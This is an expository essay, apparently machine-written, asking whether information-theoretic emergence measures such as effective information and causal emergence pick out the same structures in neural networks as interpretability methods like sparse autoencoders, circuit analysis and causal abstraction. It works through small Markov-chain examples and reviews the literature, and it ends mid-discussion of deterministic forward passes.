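# Do information-theoretic emergence measures pick out the same structures in neural networks as interpretability methods?

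## Macrovariables, features and circuits, and what a match would mean

A trained neural network has millions or billions of parameters, so understanding it requires a description shorter than the full list. Interpretability researchers look for the components or patterns behind a given behaviour in a network. Emergence researchers, many of them in complex-systems science and neuroscience, use information theory to score descriptions of a system at different levels of detail, and on some of their measures a coarse description can outscore the most detailed one. Nobody yet knows whether the two approaches favour the same high-level descriptions of a given network.

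GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a manageable example. A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification and generated sentences for it from 15 templates. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. The task remains a standard test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. The two results need not conflict, because the 99.3% figure only compares the scores of the two names.

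The way GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary" can be described in several ways. The most literal description is a full record of the numbers involved. For each token the model carries a vector of 768 values, which its 12 layers revise one after another, and a record of those values and of the neurons that compute the revisions leaves nothing out but explains very little. A shorter description uses features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, usually as directions in the space of activations. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a feature in GPT-2 small that becomes active on a name when the name follows the word "and". Wang and colleagues instead traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later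 ones. A fourth description is hypothetical, while the others come from published work. It would use a rule that reduces the model's entire internal state to one of two values, "the repeated name came first" or "the repeated name came second", and one could then check whether an emergence measure scores this two-valued description above the full one.

### Micro-units, macrovariables and mutual information

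Micro-units are the low-level parts that a measure starts from. In GPT-2 small they could be neurons, attention heads or whole layers, and the mathematics does not determine which to use. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) say that researchers using their approach must choose the parts, the target and the timescale themselves, and that any claim about emergence holds only relative to those choices.

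A macrovariable is a variable computed from many micro-units that describes the system in less detail, as temperature does for a gas. The rule for merging is called a coarse-graining. It can merge units, so that several attention heads count as one element, or states, so that several configurations of the whole system count as one. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) gives an example of merged states in a system that has eight. Each of the first seven moves to any of the seven with probability 1/7, and the eighth always leads to itself. Merging the seven into one macrostate makes the system deterministic, because each of the two resulting states always leads to itself. A search over all possible mappings finds this two-state version, which has 1 bit of effective information. Effective information is the mutual information between a system's current state and its next state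 when an intervention sets the current state uniformly at random.

A coarse-graining must also map a system's probabilities and dynamics to the macro level. In the formal treatment of *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), a rule on states maps any distribution over microstates to a distribution over macrostates. The theory of causal emergence needs the resulting table of macro transition probabilities, but this table can give wrong predictions. Suppose a system moves from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and then stays in 3, and the rule merges 1 and 2 into a macrostate A. Averaged over states 1 and 2, the probability of moving from A to A is 1/2, so the macro table predicts that a system starting in A has a 1/4 chance of being there after two steps, when in fact it is always in 3 by then. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, notes that merging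 states and merging time steps do not always commute, and concludes that coarse-grainings need consistency constraints.

Mutual information, on which all these measures rest, is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If the repeated name comes first in half of a set of prompts and second in the other half, an on-off signal in the model that always tracks the order shares 1 bit of information with it. A signal unrelated to the order shares 0 bits, and one that is wrong one time in ten shares about 0.53 bits.

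### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor micro-units, although they seem the obvious choice and interpretability researchers used them for a while. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence for this "polysemanticity", finds it in attention heads as well, and concludes that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural components. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares features to subatomic particles, which researchers have to posit and then look for.

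The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it as the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have coordinates by giving the features directions that are not at right angles. For example, two coordinates can hold three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart, and each coordinate then takes part in more than one feature. When one feature is active at strength 1, projecting onto its direction gives 1, and projecting onto the other two gives −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. When two are active together at that strength, projecting onto either one's direction gives only 0.5. The scheme therefore works as long as few features are active at once.

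A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Ge and colleagues used,

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x+b_E),\qquad \hat{x}=W_D\,f,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

Here *x* is a 768-dimensional activation vector from the language model. The encoder maps it to *f*, a vector of 24,576 latents, or 32 per dimension of *x*. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so most latents can be zero. Each column of the decoder matrix is one latent's direction, and the reconstruction is the sum of these directions weighted by *f*. The loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on the total activity of the latents, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the error. Ge and colleagues trained each SAE on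 a billion tokens of web text. They also capped the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise smaller latents with longer directions would give the same reconstruction with a lower penalty.

This loss rewards a sparse code that accurately reconstructs activations at one place in the network, and it has no term for the model's next state or output. Effective information, by contrast, concerns how one state leads to the next. In *Position*, a paper on what interpretability evidence can support, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write that training an SAE yields a sparse basis that minimises reconstruction error on the training data, but does not yet establish that its latents are the unique set of concepts in the model.

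### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. To find the circuit that produces "Mary", Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output using ablation and patching. In ablation, which removes a component, they replaced a head's output with its average over sentences of the same template that contain three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name is in a given position but removes which name it is. Patching replaces a component's output with what it computed on a different input, then lets the rest of the calculation run. If patching from a sentence with random names shrinks the score gap between "Mary" and "John", the component matters to the answer. Their variant, path patching, limits the replacement to chosen routes between components, which separates a head's direct effect on the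 output from its effect through other heads.

"Interpretability in the Wild" describes an algorithm that a person can follow. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) pass this on to three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10, steering them away from "John". The name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. With everything outside the circuit's 26 heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the score gap between the two names.

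The 87% figure is less conclusive than it sounds. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the gap fell by only 5%, because other heads, inactive until then, took over the copying. A smaller circuit without these backup heads, and without the heads that write against the correct name, came closer to the full model's gap than the 26 heads did. The smaller circuit failed more easily on a harder test, which removes the same heads from circuit and model and checks whether the two still agree, but both circuits failed an adversarial version of that test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that reproduce a model's outputs from those whose intermediate steps match the model's own. The 87% figure is evidence of the first, weaker kind of explanation, and the experiments on single heads are some evidence of the second.

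A circuit of heads still has polysemantic parts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, replaced them with SAE latents. They trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and treated each latent as a node in the calculation. Whatever an SAE failed to reconstruct, between 1% and 15% of the variance, became a node too. For each node *a* they estimated the effect of a patch on a number *m* that summarises the model's choice:

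$$\mathrm{IE}(m;a)=m\big(x_{\text{clean}}\mid do(a=a_{\text{patch}})\big)-m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

With "The teacher" as the clean input and "The teachers" as the patch input, *m* is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", and a large effect means that the node strongly influences the choice of verb. Running every patch separately would take far too long, so Marks and colleagues approximated the effects with gradients, multiplying the slope of *m* at a node by the change in that node's value. For accuracy, they took the slope at ten points between the node's clean and patch values. They kept the nodes and connections whose estimated effects were above a threshold.

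On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 such nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while the same procedure on neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Crowdworkers also rated the latents as easier to interpret. The comparison somewhat favors the latents because the error nodes are whole vectors, and Marks and colleagues concede that comparing them with single neurons is unfair. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream (the running vector that all layers read from and write to) badly damaged performance. The measurement also starts at layer 2, since early nodes tend to respond to particular words. The circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated by hand, for agreement across a relative clause, had 86 nodes and recovered only 21% of performance.

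Others soon extended this 2024 work in different directions. Ge and colleagues applied SAE latents to the "Mary" sentence itself, together with transcoders, a variant that predicts a layer's output from its input. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used SAEs to identify heads for the same task, and recovered the heads that suppress the correct name, which ACDC, an earlier automated search, had missed. A January 2026 paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, disputes the contrast with neurons. If its claim holds up, the figure of 1,500 neurons reflects the model and method used in 2024 more than anything general about neurons.

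### What each method returns

Even if both bodies of work are correct, they are hard to compare, partly because they produce different kinds of objects.

| Method | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Search for the highest effective information | A partition: which states, or which units, to merge |
| Pairwise integrated information decomposition (ΦID) | A ranking of units from most synergistic to most redundant |
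| Emergence test on a chosen macrovariable | A score for a variable that the researcher supplies |
| Sparse autoencoder | A dictionary of directions, with an activation for each on every input |
| Circuit analysis | A set of components and connections, for one behaviour |
| Causal abstraction | A mapping between a high-level model's variables and parts of the network, under which matching interventions have matching results |

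The search for effective information gives the most clearly defined object but is the hardest to run. It needs the system's microscopic dynamics, which are known exactly for a neural network, and a way to search the candidate scales. Hoel (2025) notes in *Causal Emergence 2.0* that the set of possible scales is extremely large even for small systems. If each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads could only be on or off, the model would have about 2 × 10⁴³ head states, and the search would also have to consider ways to merge them.

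The ranking comes from Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They recorded the size of each attention head's output at each of 100 generated tokens. For every pair of heads, they then estimated synergy, the information that the two carry together and neither carries alone, and redundancy, the information that each carries by itself. They averaged both measures over each head's pairs, ranked the heads on each, and subtracted one rank from the other to get the final ranking. The method is feasible on models of several billion parameters, but it discards the direction of each output, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, so a head that promotes "Mary" and a head that suppresses it could have identical records.

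A test on a supplied variable avoids both problems in principle, and a researcher could use one to score an SAE latent. *Emergence* (2025), a review, contrasts the theory built on effective information, which requires a coarse-graining, with the definition of Rosas and colleagues, which does not. As of October 2026, there seems to be no study that directly compares emergence measures with interpretability methods on the same trained model, so the available evidence is indirect. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe their approach as a "top-down" complement to circuits and SAEs, but leave its use in guiding circuit discovery to future work.

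### Four senses of a match

In the strictest sense, a macrovariable matches a feature when they are the same variable, so that on every input the value of either one determines the value of the other. In the running example, the two-valued variable for the order of the names would have to switch exactly when some latent does. If the macrovariable determines the latent but not the reverse, the macrovariable is the finer description and the match is partial. Most matches will probably be partial, because latents take graded values and macrostates are discrete.

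Two methods can also agree on how to group units. Wang and colleagues partitioned their 26 heads by hand into seven classes based on function. A search that merged the three name movers into one element would agree with them on that group, even if the merged element's values corresponded to no known feature. This kind of agreement suits circuits much better than dictionaries. Under superposition every coordinate contributes to many directions, so no partition of the coordinates can reproduce a dictionary of latents.

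Agreement about location is easier to test. It means that the heads that score high on an emergence measure are also the heads in the circuit. Some overlap would occur by chance. The name circuit in GPT-2 small contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, so the top quarter of a random ranking would include six or seven of them on average. Overlap also depends on depth. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues find the most synergistic heads in the middle layers of newer models, while the name circuit runs from the first layer to the last and does its copying near the end. A fair test would compare heads within a layer, or at least compare the emergence ranking with a ranking by depth alone.

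Even a good overlap would not show what the shared heads do. Ge and colleagues report strong consistency between their latents and the known heads, although only two of the three heads they list as steering attention away from "John" are among Wang and colleagues' four. When they swapped the opening names to "John and Mary", the model used the same heads but completely different latents. It relied on the latent for a name after "and" when "Mary" came second, and on one for the likely main topic of the text when "Mary" came first. Two methods could therefore agree on every head but disagree on every variable. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) also reports that part of the name circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium is a general routine for copying from a list of options. A ranking that points to those heads may be finding general-purpose parts with no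 special connection to names.

Finally, a match could mean that an emergence measure changes during training just when a feature or circuit forms. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues followed Pythia-1B through its training checkpoints and saw the synergistic middle appear gradually from an initially random pattern. Riedl and Rosas make a more specific conjecture about grokking, the abrupt onset of generalisation long after a network has memorised its training data. They conjecture that redundancy would dominate during memorisation and give way to synergy when generalisation begins. This is the weakest of the four senses as evidence, because many quantities change while a network learns, and two of them can change together without describing the same structure.

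The practical value of a match depends on whether it is in location or in the variables themselves. Circuit analysis needs a behaviour to explain, often one that somebody thought to test, although Marks and colleagues also built a pipeline that finds circuits for thousands of behaviours that a clustering method picks out automatically. An emergence ranking doesn't need a behaviour, so a reliable match in location would let researchers narrow the search for a capability before they patch anything. A match in the variables would also count in favour of the features, since two objectives with little in common would have led to them. A mismatch would mean that a high score can mark components on which a model depends without indicating which capability they serve, and that a low score is no reason to think a capability absent. A mismatch could also come from a poor choice of micro-units or timescale,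 so a single failed comparison would count against only that pairing of measure and method.

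## Theory: effective information and causal abstraction compared

Effective information (EI) and causal abstraction are both ways to evaluate a high-level description by the effects of intervening on a system. This is the best theoretical reason to expect them to pick out the same descriptions. EI measures how much an intervention reveals about the next state, while causal abstraction requires the high-level description to predict the intervention's result correctly. Even in some four-state systems, a description can do well on one criterion and badly on the other.

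### Effective information, determinism and degeneracy

For a system of *n* states, the mutual information behind EI is a difference between two uncertainties. Write *c* for the starting state, *E* for the next state, and *H* for entropy, the uncertainty of a probability distribution in bits. With every starting state equally likely,

$$EI=H(E)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}H(E\mid c)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who doesn't know the starting state. The other is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who does. Hoel's theory of causal emergence divides both terms by log₂ *n*, the number of bits it takes to name one of *n* states, and obtains two scores between 0 and 1:

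$$\text{determinism}=1-\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_c H(E\mid c)}{\log_2 n},\qquad \text{degeneracy}=1-\frac{H(E)}{\log_2 n}$$

$$EI=(\text{determinism}-\text{degeneracy})\times\log_2 n$$

Determinism is 1 when every state has a single successor and 0 when the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is 0 when the successors spread evenly over all the states and 1 when every state leads to the same one. Jansma and Hoel (2025) point out in *Engineering Emergence* that a system has determinism 1 and degeneracy 0 only if it is a permutation, in which every state leads to a different successor.

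Suppose that states 1, 2 and 3 each move to 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3, and that state 4 always stays put. We call this the sealed chain because the system never moves between state 4 and the others. All four states are equally likely to come next, so *H(E)* is 2 bits and degeneracy is 0. The uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, if the system started in 1, 2 or 3, and 0 if it started in 4. The average over the four starting states is 1.19 bits, so EI is 0.81 bits and determinism is 0.41.

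Merging states 1, 2 and 3 into a macrostate A gives the same two-state system as in Hoel's eight-state example, with a determinism of 1, a degeneracy of 0 and an EI of 1 bit. The size term, log₂ *n*, falls from 2 bits to 1, but the rise in determinism outweighs this loss. None of the 15 possible partitions of the four states has a higher EI. Merging only two of states 1 to 3 gives 0.92 bits, and every partition that groups state 4 with another state gives less than 0.1. On this measure, the sealed chain is a clear case of causal emergence.

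### Where the extra information comes from

The two levels weight interventions differently. State 4 gets a quarter of them at the micro level, where it is one of four states, and half at the macro level, where it is one of two. If the macrostates instead keep the weights they inherit from the micro level, 3/4 for A and 1/4 for state 4, the macro description carries 0.81 bits, the same as the micro description, and the gain disappears. Conversely, if state 4 gets half of the interventions at the micro level and each of the other three states gets a sixth, the micro description carries 1 bit.

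This holds beyond the sealed chain. The data-processing inequality guarantees that summaries of two variables never share more information than the variables themselves. When both levels use the same interventions, a coarse-graining's EI can therefore equal the micro description's but not exceed it. Any macro EI is also at most the micro system's channel capacity, which is the most information that any weighting of micro interventions can yield.

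Hoel (2016) grounds causal emergence in information theory. Hoel has since written in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, that macroscales are basically encodings that add error correction to a system's causal relationships. A good code uses only signals that can still be told apart after passing through a noisy channel. In the sealed chain, "A" and "4" are such signals, while "1" and "2" are not.

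Critics have nevertheless concentrated on the weights. Among these critics, *Causal Emergence 2.0* lists the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote about the theory on his blog, and the philosophers Eberhardt and Lee, whose other objections come up below. The Intrinsic Perspective's *A primer on causal emergence* attributes Aaronson's criticism to a misunderstanding. *Causal Emergence 2.0* gives a fuller defence, arguing that scientists already choose interventions at each scale independently. To find out how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, an experimenter tries both positions of the switch without weighting them by the number of atoms involved.

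That is a fair defence of using uniform weights to study switches. But the extra 0.19 bits in the sealed chain still come from giving state 4 more weight. Whether to call that causal power or a better choice of experiment is partly a matter of definition.

In neural networks, patched values usually come from real inputs, whereas most interventions drawn from a uniform distribution over activation states would put the network in states it never enters. For continuous activations, a uniform distribution would also require choosing a range and a set of bins. An EI search and a patching experiment could therefore disagree about the same layer simply because they use different interventions.

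### What causal abstraction requires

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer a general definition and argue that it covers circuit analysis, patching and sparse autoencoders as well. It relates a low-level model *L*, such as a neural network, to a high-level model *H*, such as an algorithm with a handful of variables. Two translations connect them. One, τ, turns a full set of low-level values into high-level values, and the other, ω, turns low-level interventions into high-level ones. *H* is a consistent description of *L* if, for every intervention *I* that ω covers,

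$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_I)\big)=\mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(I)}\big)$$

where "Solve" stands for the values that all the variables take once the model has run under the intervention. The left side intervenes on the network and then summarises the result. The right side summarises the intervention and then runs the algorithm. The two must agree.

In the stricter version, constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups, and any low-level variables left over are ignored. For GPT-2 small and the sentence about Mary and John, a candidate algorithm might have one variable for which name came first and another for the answer. If researchers set the group of activations for name order to the values it takes when the names are swapped, the network's answer has to change as the algorithm predicts.

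The framework also covers features that are directions in activation space, because the groups need not consist of whole neurons. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny model that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes the two inputs. Undoing the rotation gives two coordinates, each equal to one input, and intervening on one of them changes both hidden units.

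An EI search can express the same variable only if it merges states. The two hidden units have four joint states, and grouping these by the value of the first input recovers that input. Merging the units themselves combines both inputs, and keeping the units separate isolates neither. However, there are many ways to group states. Jansma and Hoel count 4,140 partitions for a system with only eight.

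Geiger and colleagues leave probability out because neural networks are deterministic. In a stochastic system, the requirement applies to distributions. Evolving the system and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining first and then applying the macro dynamics. For a chain with finitely many states, *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* identifies this condition with lumpability, which requires every state in a group to have the same total probability of moving into each group. The sealed chain satisfies this condition because states 1, 2 and 3 all stay in A with certainty.

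### A merge that raises EI and fails the consistency test

In a second example, the leaky chain, states 1, 2 and 3 move to state 4 with probability 0, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, and otherwise move evenly among themselves as before. Its micro EI is 0.61 bits (1.98 bits of uncertainty about the next state, minus the average of 1.37 bits that remain once the current state is known). Merging states 1, 2 and 3 into a macrostate A, which leaves with probability 0.1, the average of the three rates, raises EI to 0.76 bits.

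A search over all 15 partitions would narrowly choose this merge of states 1, 2 and 3, which scores 0.758 bits. Merging only states 2 and 3 scores 0.757. Merging 1 and 3 scores about 0.66, and merging 1 and 2 about 0.64. No partition that groups state 4 with another state scores above about 0.1.

But the instruction "set the macrostate to A" now has no single effect. An experimenter can set the system to 1, 2 or 3, and the chance of landing in state 4 is then 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The macro table gives 0.1, which is right for state 2 and for an even mixture of the three, but wrong for states 1 and 3. Eberhardt and Lee's main complaint about the theory in *Causal Emergence* (2022) is that its macrovariables make interventions significantly ambiguous. The merge fails the test of causal abstraction for the same reason.

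EI penalizes merging unlike states, because averaging them adds noise and noise lowers determinism, but it can still favor an inconsistent merge. If states 1, 2 and 3 have leaving probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, merging all three gives only 0.55 bits, barely above the micro value of 0.54. The best partition keeps state 1 separate and merges 2 with 3, for 0.68 bits. That merge is still inconsistent, because states 2 and 3 have different leaving probabilities.

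How much this matters depends on how much error one accepts. Interpretability researchers rarely find an exact abstraction, and Geiger and colleagues also define approximate ones. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* measures the mismatch as the largest gap between the two orders of operation, which it calls the closure defect. In the leaky chain the defect is 0.1, because the macro table gives 0.1 where the true value is 0 or 0.2. A researcher who tolerates that much error could accept A as a reasonable summary. The same paper observes that the original theory maximises EI, an objective that does not include this defect.

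Eberhardt and Lee also complain that marginalisation and abstraction do not commute. To marginalise is to drop a variable, such as the state at an intermediate time step. The earlier three-state example has this problem, since its macro table gave a wrong forecast over two steps. An EI search can choose a merge with the same fault. In a modified leaky chain, states 1 and 2 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, while state 3 leads to 4 with probability 0.2 and to 1 and 2 with probability 0.4 each. An EI search again merges 1, 2 and 3, raising EI from 0.70 to 0.82 bits. Averaged over its members, the merged state A moves to state 4 with probability 1/15 per step.

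According to the macro table, a system that starts in A has about a 13% chance of reaching state 4 within two steps and is almost certain to reach it eventually. In fact, a system that starts evenly spread over A has only a 1/15 chance, about 7%, of ever reaching state 4, because it can leave A only from state 3 and no state leads back to state 3. The partition with the highest EI therefore gives the wrong long-run outcome.

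The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. Suppose a system has four states that cycle from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1. Grouping them into odd and even states gives a consistent macro description, since odd always leads to even and even to odd, but it lowers EI from 2 bits to 1.

| System | States merged | Micro EI | Macro EI | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed chain | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.81 | 1.00 | Yes |
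| Leaky chain | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.61 | 0.76 | No |
| Four-state cycle | 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Four-state cycle | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 2.00 | 0.00 | No |

All four combinations occur, so neither criterion implies the other. An interpretability researcher would accept the odd-even description of the cycle as a correct account of something the system computes, but a search for the highest EI would never return it.

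### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel and his co-authors have answered the critics by arguing that causal emergence does not depend on EI and by changing the theory.

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, examined more than a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and genetics, and found macro descriptions that scored higher than micro ones on every measure. They attribute this to two components the measures share. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause, and necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when that cause is absent. Ellery Eells's measure, for example, equals sufficiency plus necessity minus 1. EI was the most conservative measure they analysed.

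Comolatti and Hoel also respond to a more philosophical objection, that EI captures only "explanatory" causation. On that view, a macro description can be more informative to a person without the macro level having any causal power. They answer that whether a stronger macroscale means more causal work, more information or more explanation depends on the measure. The objection matters little for a comparison with interpretability, since interpretability researchers want explanations. But they need those explanations to be accurate, and the leaky chain is a problem for accuracy.

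*Causal Emergence 2.0* then drops EI as the quantity to maximise. Its new score, which Hoel calls "causal primitives" (CP), is either determinism minus degeneracy, which is EI without the size term, or average sufficiency plus average necessity minus 1. The theory also replaces the search for one best scale with a path of increasingly coarse partitions that starts at the micro level, and it credits each step with the increase in CP over the previous step. The path ends at the macroscale with the highest CP, or the most detailed one if several tie, and is the longest available path to that macroscale.

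In the sealed chain, CP, calculated as determinism minus degeneracy, is 0.41 at the micro level. It rises to 0.58 after merging two of the first three states and to 1 after merging the third with them. The two steps contribute 0.17 and 0.42, for a total causal emergence of 0.59.

Without the size term, the theory can identify emergence in cases where EI does not increase. Hoel's example has eight states in two closed groups of four. If each state is equally likely to move to any state in its own group, both the micro description and the two-state macro description have an EI of 1 bit, so there is no gain under the old theory, while CP rises from 1/3 to 1. A further measure, emergent complexity, is the entropy of the distribution of gains along the path. For two otherwise similar eight-state systems, it is 2.07 bits for the one with structure at intermediate scales and 1.67 bits for the one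 without.

On the objection about weights, the revised theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* still recommends uniform weights, but the paper reports that gains in CP persist without them, even when the macro weights are just sums of the micro weights. In the sealed chain, for example, CP still rises from 0.41 to 0.81 with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. The information is 0.81 bits at both levels, so the rise comes from the divisor, log₂ *n*, which drops from 2 bits to 1. The macro description carries the same information in fewer states, which makes it a good compression, but Hoel wants the theory to detect something beyond compression.

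The version with sufficiency and necessity rises from 0.33 to 1 in the sealed chain, whichever weights the macro level uses. Much of this rise also reflects a change in what is predicted, since it is easier to predict that the system will stay in A than which of its three states comes next.

The revised theory handles ambiguity much better. Before scoring a macroscale, Hoel starts a simulated random walker on every state and compares its distribution over the next five steps at the micro and macro levels. If the two differ at all, he discards the macroscale. The merge in the sealed chain passes this filter. The merge in the leaky chain fails at the first step, because a walker on state 1 never leaves on its next move but the macro table gives it a 10% chance of leaving. The only merge that passes in the leaky chain lumps all four states together, which is useless, so the theory finds no emergence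 there. With the filter in place, *Causal Emergence 2.0* and causal abstraction agree about which merges are legitimate in every system in the table, although they still disagree about which are worth having.

Training does not force groups of activation states in a neural network to behave in exactly the same way, so a filter this strict would probably discard nearly every interesting description of a real model.

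### Engineering Emergence

Jansma and Hoel extend the theory from a single path to all paths. They compute CP for every partition, or scale, and credit it only with the amount by which its CP exceeds the highest CP of any finer partition that can be merged into it. The scales with positive credit form the "emergent hierarchy". Some systems are "top-heavy", with most of the gain near the coarsest scale, and others are "bottom-heavy". Jansma and Hoel can also build systems in which exactly one macroscale contributes, using noisy cycles that simplify only when the whole cycle is merged.

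They also drop the consistency filter, explaining that it did not significantly alter their results. That may well be true of the systems they studied, several of which consist of closed groups of states whose best merge is consistent, but the filter does matter in the leaky chain. There, merging 1, 2 and 3 gives a CP of 0.76, and the best partition below it (2 merged with 3) has 0.48, so the method assigns the ambiguous macrostate a gain of 0.28. Eberhardt and Lee's objection, which the filter had answered, therefore applies again.

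The closing section of *Causal Emergence 2.0* suggests applying the theory to AI interpretability, in particular to "the multiscale structure of deep neural networks". It cites the importance of the causal primitives and earlier work in which EI changed as artificial networks learned, but reports no experiment. The obstacle is again the number of candidate scales. Jansma and Hoel check every partition for systems of eight states, and use a greedy search, which repeatedly makes the most promising merges, for networks of 40. *Causal Emergence 2.0* also describes a shortcut that uses the singular values of the transition table to estimate the gains without searching through partitions, but it still needs the full table, which has a row for each state of the system.

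If someone did overcome this, the result would still differ in form from a dictionary or a circuit. A hierarchy in which many scales contribute has no single best set of macrovariables to compare with a set of latents, so the researcher would have to choose which level to compare, or ask whether the features appear at any level.

### Closure, and when the two accounts come together

A separate line of work builds a theory of emergence on consistency. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024; Bernhard Geiger, not the Atticus Geiger of causal abstraction) take computer programs as their model. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the details of the transistors. Rosas and colleagues look for macro processes in other systems that are self-contained in the same way, and they distinguish several kinds of closure.

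A macro process is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full micro past does. It is causally closed if the best predictor built from macro history and the best predictor built from micro history draw the same distinctions. Rosas and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent. Both conditions hold for the sealed chain, because someone who knows the system is in A learns nothing more about the macro future from hearing that it is in state 2. In the leaky chain, that extra detail improves the forecast, so neither holds.

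A macro process is computationally closed if its ε-machine is a coarse-grained version of the micro process's ε-machine. The ε-machine, which Rosas and colleagues take from computational mechanics, is the simplest machine that predicts a process as well as its full history allows. Each of its states groups together all the histories that lead to the same forecast. For macro variables computed from the current micro state, causal closure implies computational closure, but the reverse does not hold.

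The leaky chain falls between them if the system starts evenly spread over states 1, 2 and 3. Each move spreads the probability remaining in A evenly over those states, so the chance of leaving A is 0.1 at every step and the macro table's forecasts stay correct indefinitely. If the system starts in state 1 instead, the forecast for the first step is wrong. When the forecasts are correct only for certain starting conditions, the chain is called weakly lumpable. Strong lumpability holds for any start and requires every state in a group to have the same probabilities of moving to each group.

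Causal abstraction needs strong lumpability because an intervention chooses where the system starts. The two accounts therefore coincide when a search considers only strongly lumpable partitions and then ranks them by EI or CP. Every description it returns is a correct abstraction of the system's dynamics, and the score picks out those that also make causes more reliable or more distinct. *Causal Emergence 2.0* works this way, but the original theory and *Engineering Emergence* do not. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, later versions of the EI approach also require macrostates to predict microstates to within a set accuracy, which tests whether the details can be recovered from the summary. The paper argues that a usable coarse-graining needs the opposite check as well, on whether the macro dynamics reproduce the micro dynamics.

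Closure alone is too permissive to identify useful descriptions, since merging every state into one is always consistent. Rosas and colleagues give a less obvious example, a system with a component of pure noise. The noise is causally closed, since nothing predicts it, but it carries out no computation. They therefore compare ε-machines rather than raw coarse-grainings, so that the noise counts as equivalent to a variable that never changes. Hoel instead requires a gain in CP. The two criteria can give different results. In the four-state cycle, the odd-even description has a non-trivial ε-machine of its own, so Rosas and colleagues would count it as a level at which the system computes something, but it does not meet Hoel's requirement.

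Rosas and colleagues' criterion is therefore the closer of the two to what interpretability researchers do, but its partition of a system's states yields only one macrovariable for the whole system. A circuit or an algorithm has several variables that a researcher can set one at a time. A causal abstraction must give the right result for each of these interventions, and lumpability alone does not determine how to split the macrostate into parts.

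### What a deterministic forward pass leaves over

In both chains the micro system moves at random, and merging states hides some of the randomness. A neural network's forward pass has no randomness. Given the network's weights and input, each layer computes an exact function of the layer before, so a full description of the activations has a determinism of 1. Comolatti and Hoel write that the micro level tends to score higher than the macro level when the micro dynamics have no uncertainty, and *Causal Emergence 2.0* states that causal emergence vanishes when the micro level has neither noise nor several causes for the same effect.

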